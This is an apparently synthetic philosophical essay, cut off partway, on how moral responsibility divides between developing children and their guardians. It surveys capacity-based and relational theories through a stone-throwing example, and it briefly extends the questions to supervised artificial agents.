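# Who is responsible for what a developing agent does: children, guardians and artificial agents

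## The problem: an agent who acts but is not yet fully responsible

A person is morally responsible for something they did or let happen when it is fitting to praise or blame them for it. Philosophers usually study moral responsibility in competent adults, and children are a harder case. A four-year-old acts on purpose, follows some rules, breaks others and can do real damage, but few people would blame the child as they would an adult. People often do blame the adult in charge, who may not have done the harmful thing. Moral and political philosophers have long asked how responsibility divides between the child and the adult, and some now ask the same about computer systems and the people who supervise them.

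A child is playing in front of her house while a parent minds her. The parent has told her not to throw stones, but she throws one at a neighbour's parked car and cracks the windscreen. The child could be four, ten or sixteen, with the same rule, throw and damage, and the parent still a few steps away. At four, her parent will probably speak to her firmly and take her stones away. At ten, she may have to go next door and apologise. At sixteen, she can expect the neighbour to be angry with her and perhaps to have to pay part of the repair bill.

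The case raises three questions, and answering one does not settle the others. How responsible is the child for the damage? What is the parent responsible for, given that the child threw the stone? And what changes in the child between four and sixteen that could justify such different reactions? A four-year-old may bear no responsibility, and neither may her parent, who was watching closely but could not reach her in time. A sixteen-year-old may be plainly to blame, and so may a parent who saw her pick up the stone and said nothing.

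The younger child is a *developing agent*. She acts on purpose, but her *rational capacities* are not yet those of a competent adult. These capacities are her abilities to recognise reasons, weigh them and use them to control her conduct. The parent is her *guardian*, someone with authority over her and a duty to supervise her. A teacher or babysitter could also be her guardian for an afternoon.

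### From causing harm to being responsible for it

At every age the child causes the damage, but that is not enough to make her morally responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* uses a young child as an example of someone who can cause an outcome without meeting the general requirements for moral responsibility. Adults can also cause a particular outcome without being responsible for it. Someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion she had no reason to expect is probably not to blame. Besides causation, philosophers commonly require that a person control what she does and know what she is doing.

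On one standard account, having control over an action means being able to do otherwise. Harry Frankfurt challenged this account in 1969 with a story about two men, Jones and Black. Jones is considering an action that Black wants him to take, and Black can interfere with his thinking if he wavers. Jones goes ahead without wavering, so Black does nothing. It seems that Jones could not have done otherwise, yet is responsible because he acted on his own. Critics doubt that the story leaves Jones without alternatives, but it turned attention from what else an agent could have done to how the action came about.

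John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave the most influential account of this kind in 1998. In their view, an agent has the control needed for responsibility when her action comes from a process that is her own and responds to reasons. The process must register reasons in an intelligible pattern, and these must include moral reasons, though it need not register every good reason. *Reasons-responsiveness*, the degree to which an agent recognises reasons and acts on them across different situations, can be used to compare the same child at different ages. At sixteen, she would probably not have dropped the stone if the neighbour had been sitting in the car, if the parent had repeated the rule, or if a friend had mentioned what a windscreen costs, whereas at four, perhaps only hearing the parent repeat the rule would have made a difference.

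Knowledge covers what the agent was aware of and what she could and should have been aware of. A four-year-old may know that her parent forbids throwing stones but have no idea that glass cracks. What a child should have been aware of depends on what others can reasonably expect her to foresee at her age. A ten-year-old who says she never thought the glass would break therefore has a weaker excuse than a four-year-old who says the same.

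The same requirements apply to the parent, but less directly. Carolina Sartorio's principle of derivative responsibility, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that an agent who is responsible for one thing is also responsible for what it causes, provided that she meets the requirement of knowledge. If the child is responsible for the throw, she can therefore have *derivative responsibility* for the cracked windscreen. The parent may have it too, because of an earlier act such as leaving the child alone beside a heap of gravel. Omissions are harder to assess, because philosophers disagree about whether a failure to act can cause anything. Even if it cannot, it matters that the windscreen would be intact had the parent stepped in. Such acts and omissions are the parent's own conduct. *Vicarious responsibility* would also make the parent responsible for what the child did, but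 whether guardians bear any is disputed.

### Blame, duties and expectations

"Responsible" means different things in "the parent is responsible for the child" and "the parent is responsible for the windscreen". The first states a duty to watch the child and keep her from doing harm. The second is about something that has already happened, and invites blame for it. The two are connected, since guardians are usually blamed for neglecting the duty. But a parent who dozes off neglects the duty even if the child throws nothing, and a parent who took every reasonable care may still have to explain a cracked windscreen.

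Some philosophers have also tried to justify blame by its future effects. Moritz Schlick argued in 1930 that to ask who is responsible is to ask whom to punish or reward for the punishment or reward to work. This fits much of what parents do, but it makes responsibility too easy to attribute. A sharp word can change a toddler's behaviour, and on Schlick's view that would count strongly towards the toddler being responsible. R. Jay Wallace objects that such theories leave out the attitude in blame, which is directed at a particular person for a past wrong. More recent writers, including Manuel Vargas, instead justify the practice of praise and blame as a whole, on the ground that it helps people become moral agents.

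Being responsible is different from being *held* responsible by others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy links the two closely, saying that to hold someone responsible is, roughly, to respond in ways made appropriate by the judgement that they are responsible. If that is right, a parent who scolds a four-year-old has either misjudged the child or is pretending. *Responsibility and the Problem of So-Called Marginal Agents*, a paper on children and on adults with psychiatric disorders or cognitive disabilities, uses a wider definition, on which to hold someone responsible is to hold them to an expectation. People can do this through blame, praise, a demand for an apology or a plain reminder. For example, when a bored five-year-old screams in a restaurant, his parent tells him to use his "inside voice". The parent means it, and is not pretending that the child is an adult.

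The wider definition is more useful here because it lets us describe what parents do without deciding in advance how responsible the child is. It also leaves open the possibility that a parent may properly hold a child to something when a stranger may not. The neighbour who shouts at the four-year-old oversteps in a way that the child's parent does not when saying much the same thing more quietly.

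### Three senses of responsibility

Even "how responsible is the child?" can mean several things. Gary Watson distinguished two senses of responsibility in 1996, and David Shoemaker later added a third. An act is *attributable* to someone when it shows something about her character or what she cares about. She is *answerable* for it when others can ask for her reasons. She is *accountable* for it when others can fairly blame or sanction her. (Usage varies, and some writers mean by answerability something much closer to attributability.)

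These senses of responsibility may not all begin to apply to a child at the same age. The ten-year-old may well be able to explain that she threw the stone to see whether she could hit her target, or because the neighbour had kept her ball. That makes her answerable to some extent. It is harder to tell whether the throw shows lasting spite or only boredom, because her character is still forming. Accountability also raises a question of fairness, because a sanction is a burden. Watson thought it matters whether a person had a decent chance to learn to respect the standards that others apply to her. Some philosophers, whom others call attributionists, disagree. They hold that others may blame a person for an act that reflects her own judgements about what matters, whatever her upbringing. Anyone who accepts their view will probably find more children blameworthy than Watson would.

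Legal liability depends on what a court can order under the rules of a particular legal system, and those rules can differ from moral judgement in either direction. Under some rules, a court may make the parent pay for the windscreen however careful the parent was. A sixteen-year-old whose parents settle the bill may owe the neighbour nothing more in law but still deserve the neighbour's anger. Legislators also have to choose fixed ages, while a parent or a neighbour can consider the particular child.

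### Strawson's compromise and Locke's age of reason

The best-known description of the child's position comes from *Freedom and Resentment* (Strawson, 1962), a lecture on whether blame would survive the discovery that earlier causes determine everything people do. Strawson starts from what he called reactive attitudes, such as resentment, gratitude and forgiveness, which are people's responses to the good will, ill will or indifference of others. Pleas such as "He didn't know" and "He was pushed", which philosophers now call excuses, soften resentment over a single act. Other pleas, now called exemptions, put the person outside the reach of such attitudes, and "He's only a child" is one of Strawson's examples. People tend to take an "objective" attitude towards someone exempt, seeing them as someone to manage, treat or train, with whom they cannot really quarrel.

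This would put the four-year-old on one side of a line and the sixteen-year-old, presumably, on the other. Strawson thought the contrast crude and qualified it later in the lecture. Parents, he observed, cannot take either attitude to a young child in its pure form, because the child is increasingly able to take part in full moral relationships but not yet truly able to. Their treatment of her has to be a compromise, "constantly shifting in one direction", between the objective attitude and the attitudes that adults have to one another. He wrote that punishing a child is both like and unlike punishing an adult, and that "rehearsals insensibly modulate towards true performances".

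Most parents would recognise this, but it does little to answer the three questions. It gives the direction of the shift but no way to tell how far a ten-year-old has come. The word "rehearsals" suggests that early blame is only practice, so the young child is not responsible and her parents are pretending. "Insensibly modulate" suggests that the pretence ends at no particular moment, which makes it hard to deny that she is partly responsible at some stage. The passage also describes how parents should treat the child, but not what the parents themselves must answer for. Strawson did not need to go further, because he wanted the example to show that growing up is not a change from determined to undetermined behaviour, and a "penumbral area" was enough for that.

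Later philosophers have tried to make the passage more precise. Carty (2025), in *Revisiting Response-Dependent Responsibility*, takes it to mean that children gradually become partly responsible as they become more appropriate targets of reactive attitudes. That reading depends on an open dispute. Many philosophers agree that a person is responsible for a wrong exactly when reactive attitudes towards her are appropriate, but they disagree about which fact explains the other. Critics object that if the attitudes explain responsibility, a society that began to resent toddlers would make them responsible, which is absurd. Drawing on work by Audun Bengtson and Daniel Coren, Carty replies that the appropriate response to a child itself changes gradually as she grows. This removes some of the absurdity, but it does not explain why resentment is inappropriate at four and less so at ten. The natural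 place to look for an explanation is in the child.

In the *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke (1689) argued against writers who derived the absolute power of kings from the power of fathers, so he had to explain why parents may rule their children if everyone is naturally free. "We are born free, as we are born rational", he wrote, meaning that infants cannot yet exercise either freedom or reason, and that both come together with age. For Locke, freedom is acting as one chooses within the law of reason. Nobody can be under a law that has not been made known to him, and only reason makes this law known. A child who cannot yet reason is therefore neither under the law nor free, and someone else must guide him: "he that understands for him, must will for him too". Locke compares the parents' rule to swaddling clothes, which loosen as the child grows and finally drop off. This rule belongs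 to whoever cares for the child, so a foster-father has as much of it as a natural father.

Locke thus identifies something Strawson's passage does not, a single change in the child that also explains the guardian's position. That change is the growth of the child's reason, and the parent has authority where that reason still falls short. But Locke is writing about who may direct whom, and a conclusion about blame requires a further step. Franklin-Hall (2013), in *On Becoming an Adult*, reads this step into Locke's argument, taking it to imply that a child is not morally accountable until she can recognise the rights of others and her duties to them.

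Franklin-Hall also counts Locke among the sources of what he calls the Standard View, on which age matters only as a sign of competence. He doubts that this view can explain how adults treat people between about fourteen and eighteen, since adolescents have all the major mental faculties of adults, and plenty of adults are rash. He is asking when adults may overrule young people for their own good, but the same difficulty arises in the case of the stone. If reason is all that counts, the sixteen-year-old may be about as responsible for the windscreen as a grown woman would be, although she still lives under her parent's authority. Locke also did not think it was easy to say when reason arrives, and he quoted the theologian Richard Hooker's remark that common sense can discern it more easily than learning can determine it.

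### Why the same questions arise for artificial agents

An *artificial agent* is a computer system that pursues goals using representations of its surroundings. Like the child, it can do damage that nobody else specifically chose, while a person is in charge of it. This raises the questions of how far the system itself could be responsible, what its supervisor has to answer for, and whether greater ability would shift responsibility from the person to the machine. In *supervised agency*, an agent pursues a goal under rules while an authority watches and can stop it or take over. Philosophers first worked out this idea for artificial agents, but it describes the child in front of her house equally well.

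Much of this discussion is driven by worry about a *responsibility gap*, a harm for which someone ought to be responsible but nobody is. The stone can look like such a case when the child is four and the parent was careful, although many people would call it an accident. The difficulty usually passes with children, because most of them grow into adults whom others can blame, but we cannot assume that a machine will become an agent others can blame.

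## The view that responsibility grows with the child's own capacities

Philosophers often explain a child's lesser responsibility by her limited capacities. A four-year-old who breaks a windscreen with a stone does not see most of the reasons against throwing it, and she has trouble stopping herself even for the reasons she does see. By sixteen, she sees most of them and can usually stop herself. On this view, she becomes more responsible for such acts because these rational capacities grow.

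The argument for this view is that it is unfair to blame people of any age for failing to do what they were unable to do. For the same reason, an adult with severe depression may be less to blame than others for breaking a promise, so a capacity theorist needs no special rule for children.

R. Jay Wallace gave this argument its best-known form in 1994. In his account, we hold someone accountable when we are ready to resent her for breaking a moral obligation we accept, or at least think that resentment would be justified. Whether this is fair depends on what he calls her powers of reflective self-control, which are the abilities to grasp and apply moral reasons and to regulate her behaviour by them. In a passage quoted in *Responsibility and the Problem of So-Called Marginal Agents*, he writes that children lack these powers or are still acquiring them, so it would be unreasonable to hold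 them "fully accountable". A person can have these powers without using them, just as she can know how to swim without swimming. An adult who throws a stone in a temper still has the power to control herself, and others blame her for not using it. When a ten-year-old throws a stone, it is harder to tell whether she failed to use that power or does not have it.

### Fischer and Ravizza's test

To judge whether an agent is responsible for an act, Fischer and Ravizza look at the process that led to it, which they call its mechanism, and ask how that process would have worked if the agent had had other reasons. If the child threw the stone in a temper, her responsibility depends on what she would have done in the same temper given other reasons, not on how sensibly she behaves when calm.

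*Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility*, a paper on autism, explains how a standard for responsibility was reached after two others proved inadequate. Strong responsiveness requires the agent to recognise every sufficient reason to do otherwise, choose accordingly and act on the choice. This is too strict, because a shoplifter who knows that stealing is wrong and could resist, but gives in anyway, fails the standard even though he is plainly responsible. Weak responsiveness requires only one possible situation in which the agent recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise and acts on it. A shoplifter would meet this standard even if he would have stopped only on seeing a teenager reading a particular novel in the café next door. But someone who sees a reason not to steal in that and in nothing else hardly seems to understand reasons at all.

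Fischer and Ravizza settle on moderate responsiveness, which sets a higher standard for seeing reasons than for acting on them. *Receptivity*, the ability to see reasons, must be regular. The pattern of reasons the agent recognises must make sense to an outsider who knows her values and beliefs, and it must have some basis in reality. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, adapt an example in which a man counts a price of $1,000 for a Super Bowl ticket as a reason not to buy it, but not a price of $1,001 or $2,000. He has not understood what is wrong with paying $1,000. To test for this regularity, Fischer and Ravizza imagine an interviewer who asks the agent about real and hypothetical cases and looks for a pattern in her answers.

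*Reactivity* is the ability to act on the reasons one sees. Fischer and Ravizza require only that the person would act on such a reason in one possible situation, because they think a process that can move someone to act on one sufficient reason can move her to act on any. On their view, the weak-willed shoplifter is responsible because he sees reasons in a normal pattern and would have put the goods back if, say, a police officer had walked in. They also require that the process be the agent's own, which it becomes when she takes responsibility for it.

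The child who threw the stone would answer an interviewer differently at different ages. At four, she would probably agree that she should have dropped the stone if her parent had said no again, but she might see nothing wrong with throwing a toy brick, because the rule was about stones. At ten, she would see that the rule covers bricks too, that repairs cost money and that a crack is worse than a scratch. She might still not think of less familiar reasons, such as the neighbour's need to drive to work in the morning. At sixteen, her answers would be hard to tell from an adult's.

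The four-year-old may do better than this suggests. *Are Children Moral Agents?* (Cabezas, 2026) collects studies in which three-year-olds judged people who broke rules on purpose naughtier than people who broke them by accident. Four- and five-year-olds also judged the same act differently depending on whether the motive was good or bad. Cabezas concludes that young children are already moral agents. However, most of these studies asked children about characters in stories, so they are better evidence that children can recognize moral reasons than that they can act on them. Cabezas also cites a finding that bears more directly on self-control, that children of about five can generally choose a larger reward later over a smaller one now.

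Fischer and Ravizza's definition of reactivity does little to separate the three ages. A four-year-old who would have dropped the stone for an ice cream meets it. If an agent who can react to one reason can react to any, she could also have acted on any other reason she recognised. Most people who have looked after small children will doubt this, since a child can often stop for a treat or a sharp voice but not for a rule that she can recite. Michael McKenna proposed in 2005 that the agent should have to react in more than one possible situation. Coates and Swenson find this change plausible, and the way small children behave is a good reason to make it.

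The interview is weak in a different way, because the interviewer supplies the alternatives. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* cites experiments in which autistic participants reasoned well from a supposition that the experimenter stated but had more difficulty when they had to come up with the supposition themselves. One, by Peterson and Bowler, tested whether participants could work out that someone else had a false belief. Among participants who had correctly said what would have happened if some event had not, only 44% of the autistic group passed this test, compared with 76% of the typically developing group. The paper argues from such results that a person might meet Fischer and Ravizza's conditions and still not be responsible for some of what she does.

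Similarly, a ten-year-old may say, when asked, that a stone can crack glass, although she never thought of this while holding the stone. Fischer and Ravizza could reply that her responsibility depends on the process that led to her action at the time, when nobody was prompting her. That seems right, but it makes interviews a less reliable guide to children than to adults.

### Schapiro on the child's unfinished will

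Tamar Schapiro, who works in the tradition of Immanuel Kant, thinks that children differ from adults in more than how well they handle reasons. In *What is a child?*, Schapiro (1999) asks what could justify treating a person as if her choices were "not quite her own to make", and answers that a child's choices are not yet fully her own. An adult decides which impulses to act on from a settled point of view, but a young child has no unified will to govern hers. Schapiro compares this to Kant's state of nature, in which people live side by side without a government to settle their disputes. PLATO's *What is a child*, a short summary of the paper, explains that children work their way out of this condition partly through play, in which they "try on" different selves.

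In her later article *Childhood and Personhood* (2003), Schapiro distinguishes producing an action from authoring it. Someone produces an action when her own beliefs, desires and intentions bring it about. She authors it when she stands behind it, so that others may take it to represent her and hold her responsible for it. A company official can author an action she did not produce by taking responsibility for an employee's mistake. Schapiro argues that children, conversely, produce actions they do not yet fully author. She compares a child to a friend who decides, during a severe depressive episode, to quit a job she normally enjoys. The friend is in a sense no longer herself, while the child is not yet herself.

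On this account, a child may be blamed less than an adult even when she cannot plead ignorance or lack of control. Schapiro describes a six-year-old who draws on her father's desk with a marker pen, though she should have known better and could have done better. Her father may insist that she apologise and help to repair the damage, but he will typically be disappointed in her, without the resentment he might feel if his wife had done it. According to Schapiro, he is making a separate allowance for her being a child. Fischer and Ravizza have less room for such an allowance, because a girl who saw the reason not to draw on the desk and could have acted on it seems to have had all the control they require.

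It is harder to say when the allowance should end. In 1999 Schapiro suggested that children gain authority over their lives one area at a time. By 2003 she thought instead that the unfinished will justifies adult authority over children in general, and that how well children choose matters only when adults decide which particular freedoms to give them. This may reasonably justify a general practice, but blame falls on a particular child for a particular act, and the revised view is less useful for judging the ten-year-old than the original was. PLATO's summary also raises a doubt about defining adults by a unified will, since people do not seem to acquire one at the point when we ordinarily stop considering them children.

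Ray (2025), in *Parents and Peers*, tries to explain how such a will develops. A child learns from her parents to control her impulses by a rule, but the rule is still theirs. With other children she helps to make the rules, and because they treat her as able to do so, she comes to see herself that way too. A ten-year-old who argues with her friends about how to play a game would therefore be further along than one who only does what adults tell her. Ray thinks that what look like changes of degree produce a change in kind, and that there need be no identifiable moment when it happens.

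### A threshold or a matter of degree

Fischer and Ravizza treat responsibility as a threshold. A child who meets their conditions is responsible for the throw, but she may deserve less blame than an adult, because they think blameworthiness comes in degrees. A threshold fits the idea that a person either is or is not someone others can have a moral quarrel with. But a threshold low enough to include most five-year-olds does not explain why adults go easier on them. Traina (2009), in *Children and Moral Agency*, would set it very low, arguing that children and adults are nearly always moral agents and that agency requires neither autonomy nor the ability to put one's reasons into words. On such a view, almost all of the difference between a four-year-old and a sixteen-year-old has to lie in how much blame each deserves.

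Agule (2022), in *Blaming Kids*, keeps a threshold for responsibility but makes the competence required depend on who is doing the blaming. Agule argues that children may rightly blame each other, and that a varying threshold is the best way to allow for this. If the girl's stone had hit another ten-year-old's bicycle, that child could be right to blame her, even if an adult who blamed her in the same way would be expecting too much.

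Coates and Swenson think that responsibility itself comes in degrees, which they derive from receptivity and reactivity. They begin with two friends who promise to collect you from the airport and fail to come. Thomas wanted to rewatch a favourite film, while Marcia is depressed and had trouble getting off the couch. Both pass Fischer and Ravizza's threshold, since either would have left home to collect a million dollars or to escape a fire, but Marcia seems less to blame.

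To explain why, Coates and Swenson use possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone. Philosophers compare these worlds by how closely they resemble the actual one. Coates and Swenson hold fixed the process that led to the act and look for the closest world in which that process leads the agent to act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise. The closer that world is, the more reactive and the more responsible the agent is. A duller evening on television might have been enough for Thomas to act differently, while Marcia would have needed something like the fire. This is also what they mean when they say it was *harder* for Marcia to keep her promise.

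The comparison between worlds covers only the chain of causes that leads to the act. Someone who would have intervened but never did, like Black in Frankfurt's story, makes no difference. A parent standing ready to catch the child's arm therefore does not make the child less responsible for the throw, unless the parent's presence affects what the child is thinking.

Receptivity to reasons also comes in degrees. An agent is more receptive if she recognises a wider range of reasons, or recognises them in a more intelligible pattern. Coates and Swenson compare Alexandra, who is 14, with Davis, who is 37. Each has robbed a convenience store, and each would have refrained on learning that the store had security cameras, so their reactivity looks much the same. But Coates and Swenson think that Alexandra probably recognises a narrower range of reasons, and in a less intelligible pattern, because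 it takes experience to appreciate how much moral reasons matter. They accept that teenagers also tend to have more trouble controlling their impulses, which would lower her reactivity too. By the same reasoning, the stone-thrower would be much more responsible at ten than at four, and perhaps a little less responsible at sixteen than an adult would be.

In 2014, Tiboris similarly concluded that children are less responsible to the degree that they are less competent at using their moral abilities to meet the demands others make of them. This fits the ten-year-old well, since she has most of the relevant abilities but is still clumsy with them.

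The degrees view is the more plausible version for children, but its measure of reactivity sometimes gives odd results. A four-year-old is easy to distract, and the sound of an ice-cream van might have made her drop the stone. Because so little would have had to change, she counts as highly reactive. A sixteen-year-old who has held a grudge for weeks might have thrown the stone whatever anyone said, so she counts as less reactive than one who was merely bored, although most people would blame the one with the grudge more.

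Coates and Swenson answer a related objection, that their view would make racists less responsible if racists are less receptive to certain moral reasons. They reply that a person's responsibility is not much reduced if she dulled her own receptivity through earlier choices, made when she could still see the reasons clearly. The same reply may cover a teenager who kept her grudge alive, but it would rarely apply to a small child, who has not had the chance to make such choices. The ice-cream van raises a different problem, because Coates and Swenson have to rely on the child's poor receptivity to outweigh her high reactivity, and they give no rule for combining the two. Their account therefore supports comparisons, such as between the child's responsibility at ten and at four, but it does not provide a scale for measuring how responsible she is.

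### Shoemaker: responsible in one sense and not in another

David Shoemaker doubts that a single scale can describe agents at the margins of responsibility. In a 2015 book about them, he ties each of the three senses of responsibility to a different quality in the person. Attributability concerns her character, answerability her judgement, and accountability her regard for other people. These qualities depend on different abilities, so someone may be fully open to some kinds of praise and blame but not to others. Shoemaker thinks this is why people feel ambivalent about such agents.

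Shoemaker's discussion of adults with mild intellectual disabilities shows how a person can be responsible in one sense but not another. These adults can generally see another person's distress as a reason to act, and can feel some of what that person feels, but may struggle with abstract principles about what people owe to one another. *Responsibility and the Problem of So-Called Marginal Agents* reports that, on Shoemaker's account, their families and friends often hold them to many moral demands with real feeling.

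A four-year-old may be in a similar position. If she hits her brother and he cries, she may understand what she has done to him well enough to be slightly accountable, although she cannot explain why she did it. It is harder for her to see what is wrong with damaging the windscreen, because nobody is crying and she has to think about property, money and a neighbour who is not there. Neither act shows much about her character yet, though the same acts at sixteen might.

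This describes children better than a single scale does, because it allows a child to be more responsible for one act than for another at the same age. But her regard for others and her judgement both develop gradually, so we still need to ask how far each has developed.

### Do parents only pretend to blame?

If a four-year-old has little or no responsibility, capacity theorists need to explain why her parents tell her off. Wallace answers that adults often treat children "as if" they were accountable, partly because they believe this is the best way to develop children's powers of self-control. Manuel Vargas (2013) writes that much early moral education happens through "feigned attributions of responsibility". On his view, parents feign praise and blame to help children develop the capacities that real praise and blame require. According to Brandenburg (2021), in *Consequentialism and the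 Responsibility of Children*, the standard view is that adults do not, or should not, genuinely hold young children responsible.

Neither Wallace nor Vargas thinks that all blame of children is pretence. Wallace combines the idea of pretence with degrees of responsibility, and Vargas allows that young children may really be responsible in "very specific or local circumstances". There should therefore be less pretence as the child grows. A parent would be mostly pretending when telling off a four-year-old, but would mostly mean it when sending a ten-year-old next door to apologise.

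*Responsibility and the Problem of So-Called Marginal Agents* objects that this misdescribes what parents do, since most parents think they are holding their children responsible in earnest and not merely trying to change their behaviour. The objection has some force because, although people often misunderstand their own motives, it is difficult to pretend without knowing it. If most parents do not think they are pretending, "feigned" is probably the wrong word. Wallace's "as if" is safer, because a teacher can treat a nervous pupil as if he were confident, in the hope that he will become so, without putting on an act.

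A parent who tells a four-year-old not to throw stones means it, even if the parent is only pretending to be angry. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon has pointed out that we do not tell children they may hit people until they grow up. But plenty of parents would admit that they sometimes put on a stern face, perhaps while trying not to laugh.

Capacity theorists can therefore give up most of the pretence view and keep their account of responsibility. Schapiro treats discipline as a response in its own right. It comes from a supervisor whose role is to help the child meet certain standards, whereas resentment comes from an equal with a grievance. The supervisor links the child to what she did to show her that she should not become the sort of person who does such things. Brandenburg likewise argues that parents often take a "nurturing stance", in which they sincerely hold a child to the expectation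 that she will keep learning but do not hold her responsible for the harm. Both can accept that the parent means what she says and still deny that the four-year-old is to blame for the windscreen.

Parents also get angry with small children, especially when they are tired, and the anger is neither pretence nor discipline. A capacity theorist will say that the anger is real but the child does not deserve it, and many parents would agree once they had calmed down.

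Capacity theorists have a harder time explaining why some people may correct a child and others may not. If a child is screaming in a restaurant, his parent is entitled to tell him to stop but the host is not, although the child's capacities are the same in both cases. Shoemaker suggests that adults with mild intellectual disabilities may understand demands better when they come from people close to them, and this could also be true of small children. But it would not explain why a stranger should hesitate to scold a ten-year-old, who would understand the stranger well.

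## The view that responsibility arises within relationships and teaching

A child's capacities do not seem to settle who may correct her, so some philosophers start from how people hold each other responsible. One group justifies holding a person responsible by its effect on her moral agency, her ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. Another ties responsibility to expectations between particular people, such as a parent and a child.

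### Holding people responsible to improve their moral agency

J. J. C. Smart argued in 1961, much as Schlick had, that praise and blame are justified when they improve behaviour. Jefferson (2019), in *Instrumentalism about Moral Responsibility Revisited*, quotes Smart's comparison of two negligent schoolboys. Threats and promises make no difference to a boy who is too stupid to learn from them, but they can get a lazy boy to do his homework. For Smart, only the lazy boy is responsible. His view faces the same objection as Schlick's, that rewards and punishments also work on dogs.

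Jefferson keeps Smart's idea but changes the aim to improving how people think about moral matters as well as how they behave. She also applies the justification to the practice as a whole, so a particular reproach can be justified even if it does no good. A parent does not need to have the aim in mind while telling a child off. Thinking about the results every time might make the practice less effective.

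Vargas agrees that good effects justify the practice of holding people responsible, but he thinks whether someone is responsible depends on the capacities they already have. On his two-tier theory, a parent can therefore have good reason to treat a child as responsible when the child is not. Jefferson rejects this combination and defines a responsible agent as someone who can develop or maintain moral agency when others hold her responsible. On her view, a child who can learn in this way is already partly responsible, and adults' milder praise and blame reflect that.

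In *Scaffolding Agency*, McGeer (2018) explains how treating people as able to respond to moral reasons can help them become able to do so. In her view, this ability is a skill that comes in degrees and can fade. People need feedback from others to acquire and maintain it, because they work out together how they should treat one another and keep revising the answer. McGeer calls blame "proleptic", meaning that it helps bring about the ability it presupposes.

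Suppose the ten-year-old has cracked the windscreen and her parent is angry. The child is expected to respond by explaining or justifying what she did or, if she cannot, by admitting that she ignored a good reason and committing herself to doing better. If she shows that she is sorry, her parent forgives her, which makes her more confident that she can act on such reasons in future. McGeer takes the parent's remark "you could have done otherwise" to mean something closer to "you have what it takes!" rather than as a report on what was possible at the moment of the throw, and saying it to the child helps to make it true.

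McGeer thinks this also makes better sense of what people deserve. On theories like Fischer and Ravizza's, a responsible person who does wrong would have acted well in many similar situations, so her failure can look like a glitch, for which she deserves consolation more than blame. McGeer would ask whether the person deserves the feedback she needs to develop and keep her skill. She argues that withholding this feedback fails to respect the wrongdoer as a person. This is an attractive account of why a parent should not simply ignore what a child does. But a neighbour who thinks the sixteen-year-old deserves his anger probably does not mean that his anger would be good for her, and McGeer accepts that her notion of desert is not traditional.

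According to McGeer, a responsible agent needs only to be open to the influence of reactive attitudes and to experience them as "a form of moral address". Most four-year-olds have at least a little of this openness. As Brandenburg points out, it follows that children are responsible for the same things as adults and in the same way, but to a lesser degree.

### Does this make too many people responsible?

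Gogoshin (2023), in *A Challenge for the Scaffolding View of Responsibility*, divides McGeer's view into the claims that responsibility is a matter of sensitivity to moral reasons and that this sensitivity requires only susceptibility to reactive attitudes. The second claim is harder to accept for small children. A four-year-old may drop a stone because her parent's angry face frightens her, without seeing anything wrong with throwing it. McGeer can reply that the child must experience the anger as moral address, not just be frightened by it. But in a four-year-old, fright is hard to tell from the beginnings of understanding.

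Brandenburg gives two reasons for thinking such theories count too many people as responsible. McGeer and Jefferson assume that a responsible agent already has some moral agency, but it is unclear at what age a child has enough. Very young children sometimes help, share or comfort others when no adult in authority is present. If that expresses moral agency, they may already be responsible according to these theories.

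The effects of a reproach can also come late. A child may obey a rule at three to stay out of trouble, and at eight because she sees its point. If scolding her at three contributed to this change, it improved her moral agency, and Brandenburg asks why the delay should matter. A defender could reply that the scolding must work through what the child understands at the time. But then the child would need a certain capacity before she could be responsible, as capacity theorists already claim.

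In *Blaming the kids*, a talk at the University of York, Jefferson (2026) took up a further challenge to theories like her own. If people are responsible because others can influence them morally, young children should be more responsible than adults, since they are still developing and very easy to influence. A natural reply is to separate how much a person may still change from how well she takes in a moral reason when someone puts it to her. A four-year-old will probably change far more than her parent over the next ten years, but today the parent is better at seeing the force of a complaint. This reply correctly makes the adult more responsible than the child. It also brings the theory close to the view that responsibility grows with a person's present capacities.

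### Why adults hold each other to norms

Brandenburg is more concerned with what these theories imply for adults. If the only reason to hold someone to a norm is to improve her moral agency, adults should probably treat one another much more like children, explaining patiently and not bearing grudges. Brandenburg sees some appeal in this, but she argues that adults have other good reasons to hold each other to norms, even if we judge the practice only by its consequences.

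When we challenge an adult, we often do not know how he will respond. He may disagree with us about the norm or how it applies, and we may lack the time or energy to settle the matter. We therefore challenge him partly to find out where he stands. Brandenburg imagines that a friend has lied to you about having once dated your partner. He may see that he was wrong and take honesty more seriously. He may only pretend to agree because he wants you to like him, in which case you might be better off without him. Or he may believe that the lie spared you needless jealousy. You could then keep the friendship, accept that he sees such lies differently, and deal with him accordingly.

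Only the first of these responses clearly cultivates the friend's moral agency. Brandenburg calls the others avoidance and accommodation, and argues that they can also be good outcomes. Avoidance can be partial, since you can stop making appointments with someone who is always late and still enjoy his company.

Adults rarely have such reasons for holding a child to a norm. A three-year-old can disagree in what Brandenburg calls a "rudimentary" sense, but she cannot defend a view about property and accept how it affects her relationships with other children. A teenager may be able to, but Brandenburg thinks adults should still spare her most of the consequences, because childhood is partly a time for trying out opinions without losing relationships over them. If the sixteen-year-old insists that the neighbour deserved it, her parents may argue with her for weeks, but they should not end their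 relationship with her. The neighbour, however, might reasonably stop paying her to mow his lawn.

McGeer has part of an answer to this. She describes an exchange in which the person blamed becomes indignant, and the two argue about who needs to change. She also accepts blame of the dead and the absent, because it can signal to others which norms the blamer will defend. But in her ideal case the argument ends in agreement, and people need to accommodate each other when it does not. If blame is sometimes appropriate because of what it signals to others, improving the wrongdoer's agency is not its only justification. Brandenburg therefore seems right about adults, although she and McGeer differ less than it first appears.

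Queloz argues that justifying blame by its results has an "alienation effect", because it undermines the authority of the moral reasons that allow blame to work. The objection applies to children as well. A girl who discovers that her father gets cross only because it is good for her has less reason to listen to him. Jefferson can reply that the father need not think about the results while he is cross. This reply helps less when he later wonders whether he was right to be cross, because he can only answer that it worked.

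### The nurturing stance

Brandenburg's own account of children grew out of work on psychiatry. Brandenburg's *The nurturing stance* starts with clinicians who say they hold patients responsible for objectionable behaviour but consider blame inappropriate. The philosopher Hanna Pickard had proposed that a clinician should judge the patient responsible, and perhaps blameworthy, without feeling or showing resentment.

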